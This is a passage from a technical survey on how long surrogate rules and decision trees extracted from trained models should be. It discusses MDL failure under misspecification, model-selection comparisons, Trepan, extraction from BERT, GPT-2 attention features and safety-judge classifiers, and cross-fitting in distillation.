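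To check for overfitting, the researchers compared training and test AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases of a class above the others. The gap was 5 percentage points or less on 12 of the 17 datasets. On the hepatitis dataset it was 13 points, but five of the other six methods had larger gaps there.

They also report a correlation of −0.92 between compressed size on the training data and AUC on the test data, which they call a strong validation of the criterion. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because each point is a different dataset, and datasets that are easy to predict also compress well, whatever the method. A better test varies the rule list on a fixed dataset. They did this by changing the pool of candidate rules, and on 12 of the 17 datasets the pool that gave the best compression also gave the best AUC.

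All of these targets are data labels. The code would also accept a network's outputs, but the experiments don't show how long the lists would then be.

### When no permitted rule is exact

The toy network has an exact formula, and the standard two-part code selects it given enough queries. A short rule for a real network will usually have some approximation error, and the code can then keep selecting a bad rule however much data arrives. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004), Grünwald and Langford constructed problems where this happens even though a better rule with a short description is available. If the best rule is wrong on a share L* of cases, the selected rule's error rate can stay anywhere up to H(L*)/2, where H is the binary entropy in bits. The difference is largest when L* is 20%, where the selected rule can be wrong 36% of the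 time.

Zhu and Srebro found the exact worst case. As the sample grows, the error of the selected rule can approach

1 − 2^(−H(L*)),

and it can't be worse than that in the limit. For a best rule with 10% disagreement, this is about 28%.

In their construction, the label is a fair coin toss. Attribute 0 differs from the label 10% of the time. There are infinitely many other attributes, numbered from 1, and each independently differs from the label 27% of the time. Each permitted rule predicts that the label equals one chosen attribute, and naming attribute i takes about log₂ i bits.

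With m examples, a particular 27% attribute matches every label with probability 0.73ᵐ. This is tiny, but one of the first (1/0.73)ᵐ or so attributes will probably match them all. Naming that attribute takes about m log₂(1/0.73), or 0.454m bits, and it has no exceptions. The good rule takes very few bits to name, but its exceptions take H(0.1) × m, or 0.469m bits, so the bad rule gives the shorter message. More data doesn't help, because the bits needed to name the bad rule and the bits needed for the good rule's exceptions both grow in proportion to m. In the toy network, only the bits for exceptions grew that way.

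### A deterministic target is no protection

The worst case can arise even when the label is a fixed function of the input, as it is when the labels come from a network. In this construction a coin toss decides each label, and the attributes are then drawn at random so that 73% of the infinite series are true if the label is "yes" and 27% if it is "no". Anyone who could read all the attributes would know the label with certainty, so the target is deterministic. Zhu and Srebro don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from how they generate the data.

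In the 2004 construction for MDL, by contrast, some examples are "hard". On those, the bad attributes are coin tosses and only the good attribute helps predict the label. The good attribute is sometimes wrong, so the input doesn't determine the label. Random labels can therefore cause the failure, but they aren't necessary for it.

When one permitted rule is correct except for label noise that is equally likely on every input, the error of the rule chosen by the standard code eventually approaches the best achievable error, though there is no general limit on how long this takes. But most surrogates' mistakes are concentrated on particular kinds of input, and Grünwald and Langford show that this alone can keep the chosen rule's error from approaching the best achievable.

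However, this failure can't last forever if the set of formulas is finite. Grünwald and Langford point out that it requires a class of rules that can produce every pattern of answers on arbitrarily many inputs. In the construction above, finding a bad attribute that fits 1,000 examples perfectly takes about 10¹³⁷ attributes. A network with 68 yes/no inputs has too few, and with enough queries minimum description length selects the best permitted formula.

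A few hundred queries give less reason for confidence. With 68 attributes and three connectives, there are up to 2²²¹ strings of length 36, so many could fit by chance. The theorem doesn't imply that the code will choose one of these accidental fits, only that a short total length doesn't guarantee that it won't.

### Charging more for the rule

One remedy is to multiply the bits for the rule by a weight λ before adding the bits for exceptions. The standard code has λ = 1. When L* is 10%, Zhu and Srebro's formula gives a worst-case limit of 28% for λ = 1, 17% for λ = 2 and 11% for λ = 10. No fixed weight brings the limit down to 10%, but a weight that grows like the square root of the sample size does, and the excess error then shrinks roughly like one over that root. If the weight grows to more than ten times the sample size, the rule with the fewest bits can be chosen however badly it fits,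 and the error can approach 50%.

Grünwald and Langford give another remedy, which selects the rule with the lowest value of

(sample error) + √[(b ln 2 + ln n) / 2n],

where b is the number of bits in the rule. This is close to the uniform bound from the previous section, with a separate margin for each rule, and it also approaches the best error for every target.

Both remedies slow the growth in length. The table shows the number of queries at which each formula for the toy network becomes the selected one, again using expected disagreement.

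| Formula selected | Standard code | Grünwald and Langford's bound | Rule's bits multiplied by √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 9 | 57 | 72 | 3,200 |
| Length 17 | 217 | 1,350 | 47,000 |
| Length 36 | 350 | 4,100 | 123,000 |

The last column shows that protecting against the worst case can greatly increase the number of queries needed to select the exact formula. Even at 10,200 random queries, when the sample probably contains every possible input, the square-root weight selects length 9. A smaller multiple of √n would also work in the long run. The multiple that minimises Zhu and Srebro's error bound, leaving out its constants, would select the exact formula from about 860 queries, but calculating it requires knowing how many bits the best rule has, which is what the person is trying to find out.

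### A race between three methods

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, compared MDL with two other methods on a problem where they could calculate the true error exactly. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The target function splits this range into 100 equal intervals, labelled alternately "yes" and "no". Noise then reverses each label with a fixed probability, 20% in the main experiment. A candidate rule is any function with at most d switches between "yes" and "no", so d serves as the rule length. For every d, an exact search finds the function with the fewest mistakes on the sample.

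The three methods differ only in how they choose d from a sample of size m:

- **MDL** minimises H(sample error) + H(d/m), the bits per example for the mistakes and for the positions of the switches.
- **Penalised risk** minimises the sample error plus (d/m)(1 + √(1 + (sample error) × m/d)), a simplified version of a bound by Vladimir Vapnik.
- **Hold-out validation** fits on 90% of the examples and chooses the d with the lowest error on the other 10%. This is cross-validation with a single split.

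With 20% noise, MDL had the lowest true error below about 1,000 examples. Penalised risk had the lowest from there to about 2,500, considerably below MDL's. Beyond that, MDL, penalised risk and hold-out validation were nearly equal. Hold-out validation was never the best, but it stayed close to the best method and clearly beat each of the other two at the sample sizes where they were weak.

MDL's bad stretch came from fitting the noise. For a long time it selected the shortest function with no mistakes on the sample at all. With s true intervals and noise rate η, Kearns and colleagues estimate that such a function needs about

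2η(1 − η)m + (1 − 2η)²s

switches. For 2,000 examples this comes to 676, when the right number is about 100. The arithmetic of the code explains the choice. The 676 switches cost 0.92 bits per example, while 100 switches plus a list of the 20% of labels that are wrong cost 1.01. At 4,000 examples the comparison comes out at 0.91 against 0.89, and MDL drops to about 100 switches. With 40% noise, 15,000 examples weren't enough for this correction.

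Below 1,000 examples, the same tendency helped, because using too many switches did less harm than using too few. Penalised risk used too few, about 40 at 500 examples. Changing the penalty weights didn't make either method good at every sample size. Halving the penalty in penalised risk helped with small samples but caused overfitting with larger ones, and raising the penalty in MDL made it slow to add switches it needed.

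Without noise, the estimate reduces to s, so the shortest function that fits everything has about the right number of switches. This is encouraging when the rule describing a network can use all of the network's inputs. But if the rule can't express the network exactly, the difficulty can return, because the procedure may fit the remaining disagreements one by one.

How strongly MDL favours this depends on the code. In the interval problem, an extra switch takes about as many bits as an extra exception, so removing mistakes by adding switches adds little to the total description length. In the toy network's code, adding a single memorised "yes" input to a formula takes at least 20 symbols, or 74 bits. Grünwald and Langford report that Viswanathan and colleagues reran the interval problem in 1999 with a slightly different code, which accounted for how precisely a switch needs to be located,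 and that MDL then apparently did quite well.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that no penalty can remove the weakness entirely. Their proof covers every method that uses only the sample error and d/m, including MDL and penalised risk. They construct two problems. In the first, the sample error falls steadily as d grows, but the best choice is d = 0. In the second, the sample error hardly moves until d reaches half the sample size, when the rule becomes exact. Any penalty strict enough to prevent overfitting on the first problem makes the method stop too early on the second. Hold-out validation does well on both because it measures the error on new cases instead of inferring it from the sample.

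Another of their theorems bounds the error of hold-out validation. With high probability, its error is at most what any other reasonable method would reach given only the 90% of examples used for fitting, plus a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number held out. Holding out 10% can matter if the error drops suddenly at a certain sample size, but extra queries to the network make up for it. MDL is more attractive when queries are limited, which is also when the choice of code matters most.

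## Rules extracted from real networks and how long they had to be

Researchers have fitted rules to the outputs of trained models since the 1990s. In most of the studies described here, they fixed the size of the rules in advance, or tried several sizes and reported the results, instead of using held-out data to choose. The results still help in choosing a length, because they can show whether a rule failed through estimation error or approximation error. Estimation error calls for more queries or a lower limit on length, while approximation error calls for longer rules or a rule language better suited to the network.

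### How Trepan grows a tree

Trepan, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, begins with a tree that gives every input the same answer and then replaces one leaf at a time with a question. To choose the leaf, it computes

(share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (share of those on which the leaf disagrees with the network).

Trepan expands a leaf that receives 20% of inputs and gets 10% of them wrong (a score of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02) before a leaf that receives 2% and gets half of them wrong (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01).

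Ordinary tree learners run short of data as they go down the tree. With 300 patients and four levels of questions, the average leaf holds about 19. Trepan makes up the shortage by generating inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the way to a leaf and querying the network on them. It draws each attribute at random from its distribution in the training data. In the 1995 experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question.

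A leaf stops growing once the network has given the same answer there often enough. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, gives the number of unanimous answers needed as

z²(1 − ε)/ε,

where ε is the share of exceptions allowed and z depends on the confidence required. For 5% exceptions and 95% confidence (z = 1.645), that is 52 answers.

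A test in a Trepan tree can involve several attributes at once. An "m-of-n" test is true when at least m of n listed conditions hold. The majority in the toy network is the single test 2-of-{x1, x2, x3}, while a tree that tests one attribute at a time needs five tests for it. The number of nodes therefore understates the length of a Trepan tree, so Craven and Shavlik also count the attributes named in the tests.

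The extracted trees were capped at 15 internal nodes (nodes that apply a test) on all four datasets, and no validation set was used to choose their size. They averaged 9 to 12 internal nodes, included 21 to 36 attributes, and agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases.

### Choosing the size by held-out fidelity

The thesis adds a validation set. Trepan adds one question at a time, so a single run produces a series of progressively larger trees. Trepan scores them all on held-out cases and returns the one with the highest fidelity. In these experiments, Craven raised the cap to 31 internal nodes, held out 10% of the cases, and used at least 10,000 inputs for each question.

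Four datasets appear in both the 1995 paper and the thesis. The networks have the same accuracies in both, so they are probably the same networks.

| Dataset | Fidelity, 1995 | Fidelity, 1996 | Internal nodes, 1995 | Internal nodes, 1996 | Attributes named, 1995 | Attributes named, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% | 11.8 | 10.7 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 85.7% | 89.1% | 9.2 | 11.7 | 23.8 | 105.5 |
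| Protein coding (DNA) | 92.4% | 94.1% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 96.8% | 11.2 | 11.5 | 20.8 | 29.7 |

Fidelity rose on all four datasets while the number of nodes hardly changed. The rules got longer because each test named more attributes. This is consistent with the useful length of a rule growing with the number of queries, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because Craven also widened the search for m-of-n tests and changed how Trepan generates its inputs between the two versions.

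He did worry about overfitting inside a node. With many inputs and many possible conditions, a search can easily find small improvements by chance, so Trepan adds a condition only if a significance test shows that it changes how the inputs divide. As the sample grows, smaller differences pass the significance test, which may partly explain why the tests at the nodes became longer.

On five of the thesis's six datasets, the average tree had 9 to 12 internal nodes, far below the cap of 31. The exception was NETtalk, which involves predicting the stress pattern of English words from their spelling. Its trees averaged 26 internal nodes and 91.0% fidelity, and they were less accurate on the true labels than trees that another learner grew directly from those labels. Craven blames this mostly on the cap, which kept the rules too short.

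How much the held-out cases could contribute depended on how many there were. Each heart-disease training set has about 273 patients, so 10% of it is 27. One disagreement changes the score by almost 4 percentage points, and trees of quite different sizes will often tie. The protein-coding data provide about 1,500 held-out cases. There the chosen trees averaged only nine nodes, which is better evidence that further questions had stopped helping. (Trepan also merges branches that lead to the same answer, so the tree it selected may have been somewhat larger than the one it returned.)

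### Labels and outputs side by side

A direct test of whether cross-validation transfers would take one dataset and one class of rules and choose the rule length twice, once to fit the true labels and once to fit a network's outputs. Craven's experiments come fairly close to this. He also grew trees from the labels with ID2-of-3+, a learner that uses the same kind of m-of-n tests as Trepan, and chose how heavily to prune them by cross-validation within each training set.

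| Dataset | Attributes named, tree fitted to labels | Attributes named, tree fitted to network |
|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 344 | 71 |
| NETtalk | 258 | 69 |
| Heart disease | 37 | 24 |
| Promoters | 41 | 106 |
| Congressional voting | 15 | 30 |

Trees fitted to the network were not consistently longer or shorter than trees fitted to the true labels. On protein coding, the tree fitted to the network was more accurate on the true labels (93.1% against 91.9%), although it used about a fifth as many attributes.

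Several differences in the set-up could explain the results in the table. The trees fitted to labels had no size cap and were learned from only the recorded cases, while Trepan could query the network as often as needed. Cross-validation also had less control over the trees fitted to labels, because it could choose only how strongly to prune them, and even strong pruning may leave a large tree when there is plenty of data. The two longest trees come from the two largest datasets in the table. Craven also chose problems on which networks beat trees, so the results may not hold where trees learned from the labels do just as well.

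### New queries at every split

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) extends the idea of querying the model. Its method fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs, then grows a tree greedily. At each leaf, it draws new inputs from the part of the distribution that reaches that leaf, queries the model on them, and picks the split that best separates the model's answers.

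An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, collecting 1,000 examples there takes about a million draws. In practice, the method runs out of new examples deep in the tree, where an ordinary learner also has too few.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per split grows, their tree approaches the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data, so the estimation error goes to zero. The theorem does not bound the disagreement between the unlimited-data tree and the model, which consists of the approximation error and any further loss from growing the tree greedily.

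They compared their trees with those of CART, a standard tree learner that makes no extra queries. Fidelity for the three neural networks that classify patients is measured by F1 score. This combines the share of the tree's positive answers that are also positive in the network with the share of the network's positive answers that are also positive in the tree, and it equals 1 for a perfect match.

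| Network's task | CART | New queries at each split |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.820 | 0.842 |

For dermatology, the new queries removed about nine tenths of CART's shortfall from a perfect score. The CART tree's main problem there was too little data, and a tree could describe the network almost perfectly. For the other two networks, the queries removed only about a seventh and an eighth of the shortfall. Most of what remains probably has another cause, such as a tree that is too small, a greedy search that misses better trees, or generated inputs that don't resemble real patients. (The prostate data cover only 97 patients, so differences of two points there are uncertain, even though the scores are medians over 20 random splits of the data.)

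The new queries also helped in every other comparison, including two networks that predict numbers. For one that predicts student grades, the mean squared error relative to the network fell from 5.10 to 4.27.

Bastani and colleagues varied the size of the tree for two other models. The main one, a random forest rather than a neural network, predicts diabetes risk from 384 attributes. Their trees had higher fidelity than CART and born-again trees at every size, and they report that the new samples greatly reduced overfitting in the larger trees. This suggests that long rules overfit largely because so little data reaches the lower parts of the tree, and that querying the model for more data can correct this.

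More samples also made the trees more repeatable. For the diabetes forest, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees with each method, compared them in pairs, and measured the share of corresponding nodes that split on the same attribute at the same threshold.

| Samples per split | Born-again trees | New queries at each split |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Even with 20,000 samples per split, a third of the nodes differed from one extraction to the next.

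The diabetes tree also shows something a shorter description would leave out. It has 31 nodes, and one of its lower branches covers patients over 50 with high cholesterol. The forest rates these patients as low risk if they have any of several diagnoses unrelated to diabetes, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that the diagnoses were a sign of a recent visit to a doctor, who may have advised the patient on lowering the risk. If so, the forest would rate patients as low risk even though they need preventive care to continue. None of the attributes in this branch is among the 40 that most influence the forest overall, so a rule limited to those 40 would not reveal the problem.

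Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students questions about the tree and about a much shorter rule list for the same forest. The students answered at least as accurately with the tree. When asked which lines of the rule list apply to patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. A reader of a rule list has to remember that a line applies only if all the earlier ones have failed.

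### A guarantee that needs a good tree to exist

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, calculated in advance how many queries they would need. Their theorem concerns a finite set of |H| permitted trees. If someone makes at least k/ε random queries, and at least

(1/ε)[ln(|H|(k + 1)ε¹⁻ᵏ/δ) + k] + k,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted tree that makes at most k mistakes on the sample disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of all inputs. For trees with 10 internal nodes over 22 attributes, with k = 10, ε = 20% and δ = 10%, they arrive at 409 queries.

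The theorem assumes that one of the permitted trees matches the model exactly. Most of the proof doesn't need this assumption. It bounds the chance that a bad tree makes at most k mistakes and adds up these chances over all the permitted trees, which works for any fixed target. The assumption ensures that some permitted tree makes at most k mistakes. If the permitted trees are too small to describe the network, they may all make more than k mistakes, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about any of them.

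For example, the toy network's best formula of length 9 disagrees with the network on 6.25% of inputs, so we would expect about 26 mistakes in 409 queries, well over the limit of 10. The uniform bound from the section on cross-validation would still apply to this formula, because that bound allows any number of mistakes.

As printed, the formula also gives too few queries when ε is small. Suppose there are only two permitted trees, one exact and one wrong on 2% of inputs, with k = 0, ε = 1% and δ = 10%. The formula gives a negative number, which implies that one query is enough, but the wrong tree passes a single query 98% of the time. The standard Occam bound gives 300. At ε = 20% the formula's error is harmless, and a direct binomial calculation confirms that 409 queries are enough for the trees with 10 internal nodes.

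Ozaki and colleagues applied the method to four language models of the BERT family, which date from 2018 and 2019. The models filled in the first word of sentences that give a person's period of birth, place of birth and occupation, and the output was "he" or "she". With five periods, nine places and eight occupations, there are only 360 such sentences, so the researchers could also calculate the exact disagreement over all of them. These are the averages for trees with up to 10 internal nodes and 409 queries:

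| Model | Disagreement on the sample | Disagreement on all 360 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| BERT-base | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| BERT-large | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The overfitting gaps are real but small, and all the disagreements are far below the 20% that the theorem allows. If the draws were uniform, 409 of them would leave about a third of the 360 sentences unseen. For RoBERTa-base, the tree would then have to be wrong on roughly 13% of the unseen sentences to produce the figure in the last column. Querying each sentence once would have left none unseen, with fewer queries and in less time, since the 409 queries to RoBERTa-base took almost 11 minutes and fitting the tree took less than a millisecond.

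For two of the models, the theorem did not cover every run. Over ten runs, the trees for RoBERTa-base averaged 8.2 mistakes on the sample (standard deviation 4.4), and those for BERT-base averaged 9.1 (standard deviation 3.7). With these averages, such wide spreads are possible only if at least one run for each model exceeded the theorem's limit of 10 mistakes.

Ozaki and colleagues tried trees with 3, 6, 10 and 18 internal nodes, and the disagreement over all 360 sentences fell as the trees grew. So the smallest trees were too small, and the larger ones did not overfit in the stricter sense, where held-out disagreement rises. But their formula gives larger trees more queries (with k = 10, 277 for 3 nodes and 474 for 18), so some of the improvement may come from the extra queries.

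### A hundred patterns for one feature

In the BERT study, a few questions about occupation capture much of the model's behavior because the task is narrow. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe parts of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on ordinary text. They targeted internal quantities instead of the model's final output, but these are also fixed functions of the text.

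GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Friedman and colleagues trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each head's output as a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. The rules must predict whether a feature is active, meaning above zero.

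The basic rule is a skip-gram, a pattern of two tokens with any text between them. For example, one feature in the first layer is active mainly when the current token is "then" and "If" appeared earlier. Other features respond to many such pairs, so their description is a list of skip-grams joined by "or". To find the pairs, Friedman and colleagues used the head's weights to narrow hundreds of millions of possible pairs to 10,000, then ranked these by how strongly each affects the feature on a small set of training texts.

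Friedman and colleagues found that around 100 skip-grams describe a majority of features well. Written as a formula, 100 skip-grams have 200 attributes, 100 "ands" and 99 "ors", for a length of 399. The formulas that Jaakkola and colleagues suggested for their data labels had lengths of 6 to 8. If every feature needed 100 skip-grams, describing all the features in GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would take about 29 million skip-grams. Features in later layers needed more skip-grams and still had lower scores, which Friedman and colleagues suggest could be due to the features they used as building blocks.

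The scores improved as the lists grew longer, so there was no sign of overfitting in the stricter sense, but the test was unlikely to reveal it. The positive examples were the texts on which a feature was most active, and the negative examples were random texts on which it was inactive. Adding a pattern to a list joined by "or" can only make the list match more texts. An accidental pattern would cause the most errors on texts that resemble the positive examples but leave the feature inactive, and a random sample seldom includes such texts. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore favours rules that match too much over rules that match too little.

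Some of the failures occurred because the rule language has no "not", regardless of rule length. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. No number of skip-grams joined by "or" can express this exception. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a feature's main skip-gram also contained a suppressing feature of this kind. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect by adding one to four copies of a suppressing token to the start of texts that activate first-layer features. The average activation fell further with each copy.

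Some features depend on counting, such as one that tends to be more active the more often the word "games" has appeared. A Boolean formula can express "at least three times", but it has to list the possible combinations of positions, which makes it very long. Adding "at least three" to the rule language would help more than raising the cap on rule length.

### Short rules with complicated conditions

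A richer language can shorten the rules by moving complexity into their conditions. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, use rules to describe language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. The conditions are concepts, such as "distressing imagery" or "culinary context", and checking them takes some understanding of the text.

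Their method first explains individual decisions. For example, when a judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful, one language model proposed concepts for and against the decision. A standard technique then identified the words that had most influenced the judge, and another language model discarded any concept those words didn't support. A second stage, GloVE, merges similar concepts from many explanations into general rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B".

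Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to individual words. The table shows each method's fidelity to two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
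| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

Fidelities of 57% and 60% are not much better than chance, although Gajcin and colleagues call GloVE's fidelity consistently high. Some of the highest figures come from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain harmful prompts, so a rule that labelled everything harmful would agree with a competent judge on nearly all of them. XSTest is harder because it includes safe prompts that sound dangerous.

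It is difficult to tell whether GloVE's weaker results come from overfitting or from rules that are too simple. The fidelity measure averages over a dataset without separating the prompts used to form the rules from new ones, and the tables don't show how fidelity changes with the number of rules. Scores for the full version of GloVE also differ between the main table and a second table on the effect of leaving out part of the method. They fall from 83% to 74% on OpenAIMod with Granite Guardian and rise from 70% to 77% on SafeRLHF with LlamaGuard.

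The rules were not much use to people either. Gajcin et al. gave each of 18 colleagues rules from either GloVE or GELPE and asked them to predict a judge's decisions on ten XSTest prompts. Participants with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those with GELPE's rules 58%. The researchers acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the explanations.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, a 2026 paper on graph networks, reports the number and length of its rules. The network classifies scientific papers by the words in them and in the papers they are linked to by citations, and its scores are a linear function of those words. Both the paper's method and the competing LogicXGNN fit a decision tree with at most 12 questions in a row, a limit the authors set in advance. Each path through the tree is one rule.

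| Dataset | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules, LogicXGNN | Conditions per rule, LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 8.1 | 78.6% | 318 | 9.4 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 9.5 | 76.6% | 445 | 9.6 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 4.2 | 69.7% | 153 | 7.6 |

LogicXGNN has about four to six times as many rules but lower fidelity on all three datasets, so the extra rules did not make up for its less suitable conditions. Even the shorter rule set for Cora contains about 620 conditions. But the ten rules that apply most widely cover 80% of the papers, so a reader could learn much of the description from those.

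Each of the better conditions tests whether a certain word belongs to the explanation of the network's decision about a paper. An explanation is a set of word occurrences that fixes the decision and would no longer do so if any were removed. On PubMed, these explanations contain 629 word occurrences on average, so a rule with four conditions depends on a calculation much longer than the rule itself.

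That calculation also starts from the network's answer. If a word counts towards only one class, it can appear in an explanation only when the network has chosen that class, so a condition about the word can reveal the answer that the rule is supposed to predict. Applying the rules to a new paper also requires running the network first. The method fits the tree to a table with a row for every paper and then measures fidelity on the test papers, so the test papers may have helped to fit the tree. The 99.9% on PubMed is therefore weak evidence that 31 short rules could predict the network's answers from the text and citations alone.

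## Which inputs the agreement was measured on

Premise 3 of the argument for transfer is that held-out disagreement estimates disagreement on new inputs. This assumes that the held-out and new inputs come from the same source. People often break this assumption, either by querying the network on its training inputs or by fitting a rule to one kind of input and applying it to another. Cross-validation can't detect either problem, because all its folds come from the same collection of inputs.

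### Inputs that trained the network

The easiest inputs to query are the network's training inputs, because whoever trained the network already has them. If cross-validation uses these inputs, the network has been trained on the ones left out in each round, even though the rule has not been fitted to them. A network that has memorised its training labels returns the recorded label for every one of these inputs, so fitting a rule to its outputs is the same as fitting it to the labels. Cross-validation therefore gives the same scores and selects the same rule length as it would without the network.

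This matters even when memorisation is incomplete. Wherever the network's output equals the label, a rule that agrees with one also agrees with the other. On any set of inputs, a rule's fidelity and accuracy therefore differ by at most the network's error rate on that set. If a network gets 99% of its training labels right, a rule's fidelity and accuracy on the training set differ by at most one percentage point.

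Suppose that correct loan decisions follow a short rule, but a clerk recorded the opposite decision for a random 10% of the training cases. The network memorises every recorded decision, including the wrong ones, which is possible only if applications with conflicting decisions differ in something the network reads. The short rule matches the network on 98% of new applications, where the network has no recorded decision to repeat, but on only 90% of the training cases. Using more cross-validation folds won't close this gap, because the network repeats the clerk's mistakes in every fold.

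The memorised mistakes also affect which length does best. Suppose the correct rule uses enough attributes to divide the inputs into many cells, and the fitting sample has one input from each cell. A long formula copies the network's answer in every cell. A shorter formula ignores some attributes and differs from the correct rule on 7% of inputs. If the network's departures from the correct rule are scattered at random, the expected disagreements are:

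| Inputs used for fitting | Inputs used for scoring | Long formula | Shorter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Other training inputs | 18% | 15.6% |
| Training | Fresh | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Fresh | Other fresh inputs | 3.9% | 8.7% |

Two answers from the same cell differ when exactly one of them is a memorised mistake, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. When both formulas are fitted to training inputs, the shorter one has lower held-out disagreement and describes the network better. But a long formula fitted to fresh queries would have had less than half the shorter one's disagreement. The clerk's mistakes limit the useful length here, just as label noise does on ordinary data.

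Now suppose the clerk made no mistakes, so the recorded decisions follow the short rule exactly. The network reproduces all of these decisions but gets 15% of new applications wrong. The short rule scores 100% in every fold, but its fidelity on new applications is 85%. A longer rule might describe the network's errors, especially if they mostly affect one type of applicant, but cross-validation selects the short rule because the training inputs contain no examples of those errors.

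Reusing training inputs makes the rule look worse than it is in the first case and better in the second, so no standard correction would work for both. Comparing the network's accuracy on training and new inputs gives some indication of how misleading the reuse is. If the network gets 91% of training labels and 90% of new labels right, it has probably memorised little, and reusing its training inputs may do little harm. If the figures are 100% and 85%, scores on the training inputs are a poor guide to the rule's fidelity on other inputs.

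### A current code example and a safer split

The five-line example in *ReasonX*, which the first section used to introduce surrogates, fits a decision tree to the network's predictions on its training inputs. The example dates from 2026, so the practice is current. It is meant to show how to use the software, and a small network trained on a large dataset may not memorise much. But anyone who applies the same code to a network that has memorised its training labels will get a tree fitted to those labels.

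The experiments in the same paper are more careful. They use 70% of each dataset to train the black box, then split the rest, with 70% for fitting the surrogate tree and 30% for scoring it. The black box is a set of boosted trees, and the surrogate checks at most three conditions per case. On a census dataset of 48,842 people, this leaves more than 10,000 inputs for fitting and about 4,400 for scoring, and the tree's fidelity is 92.1%. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 loans, it leaves only 210 for fitting and 90 for scoring. The fidelity there is 76.7%, and agreement on a single loan changes it by more than a percentage point.

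With a small dataset, this split leaves little data in each part, but new inputs can often make up for that. They don't need labels, because the network supplies the outputs. A bank could use applications that arrived after the network was trained, even though it doesn't yet know whether those borrowers will repay.

### Retraining the network for each fold

If no fresh inputs are available, cross-fitting can make the training inputs usable. In *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021) applied it to knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". Students are usually trained on the teacher's outputs for the same data the teacher was trained on. Dao and colleagues proved that this can fail badly when the teacher overfits. They constructed a problem in which the student's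 error stays above a fixed level however much data there is, because the teacher's outputs on its training inputs don't reflect its outputs on new ones.

Cross-fitting has three steps:

1. Split the training data into equal parts.
2. For each part, train a separate teacher on all the other parts.
3. Record each teacher's outputs on the part it didn't see, and fit one student to all these outputs together.

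The student can then learn from every input, and each output comes from a teacher that never saw that input's label. In the constructed problem, the cross-fitted student's error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Cross-fitting also improves the general error bounds. The bound for ordinary distillation depends on the richness of the teacher's class of functions, which can be very high for a large network. With cross-fitting, that part of the bound depends only on the student's class.

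Dao and colleagues tested cross-fitting with random forests as both teachers and students, and it improved the student's AUC by up to 4 percentage points on a credit dataset. They also trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard photo dataset, and turned off the usual random flipping and cropping to encourage the teachers to overfit. In that experiment, cross-fitting and a second correction raised the student's accuracy by up to 1.5%. Cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers.

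All these gains are in the student's accuracy on true labels. Dao and colleagues treat the teacher's outputs as estimates of the true class probabilities, so they have no reason to preserve the teacher's mistakes, though a description of the teacher would have to include them.

In the two loan examples, cross-fitting would give roughly the right averages. Each retrained network is evaluated on applications that were left out of its training data, along with the clerk's decisions on them, so the short rule would score about 98% in the first example and about 85% in the second. Each retrained network has somewhat less training data, which could make it slightly worse. But with five parts, the scores come from five retrained networks, while the bank uses a sixth, trained on all the data.

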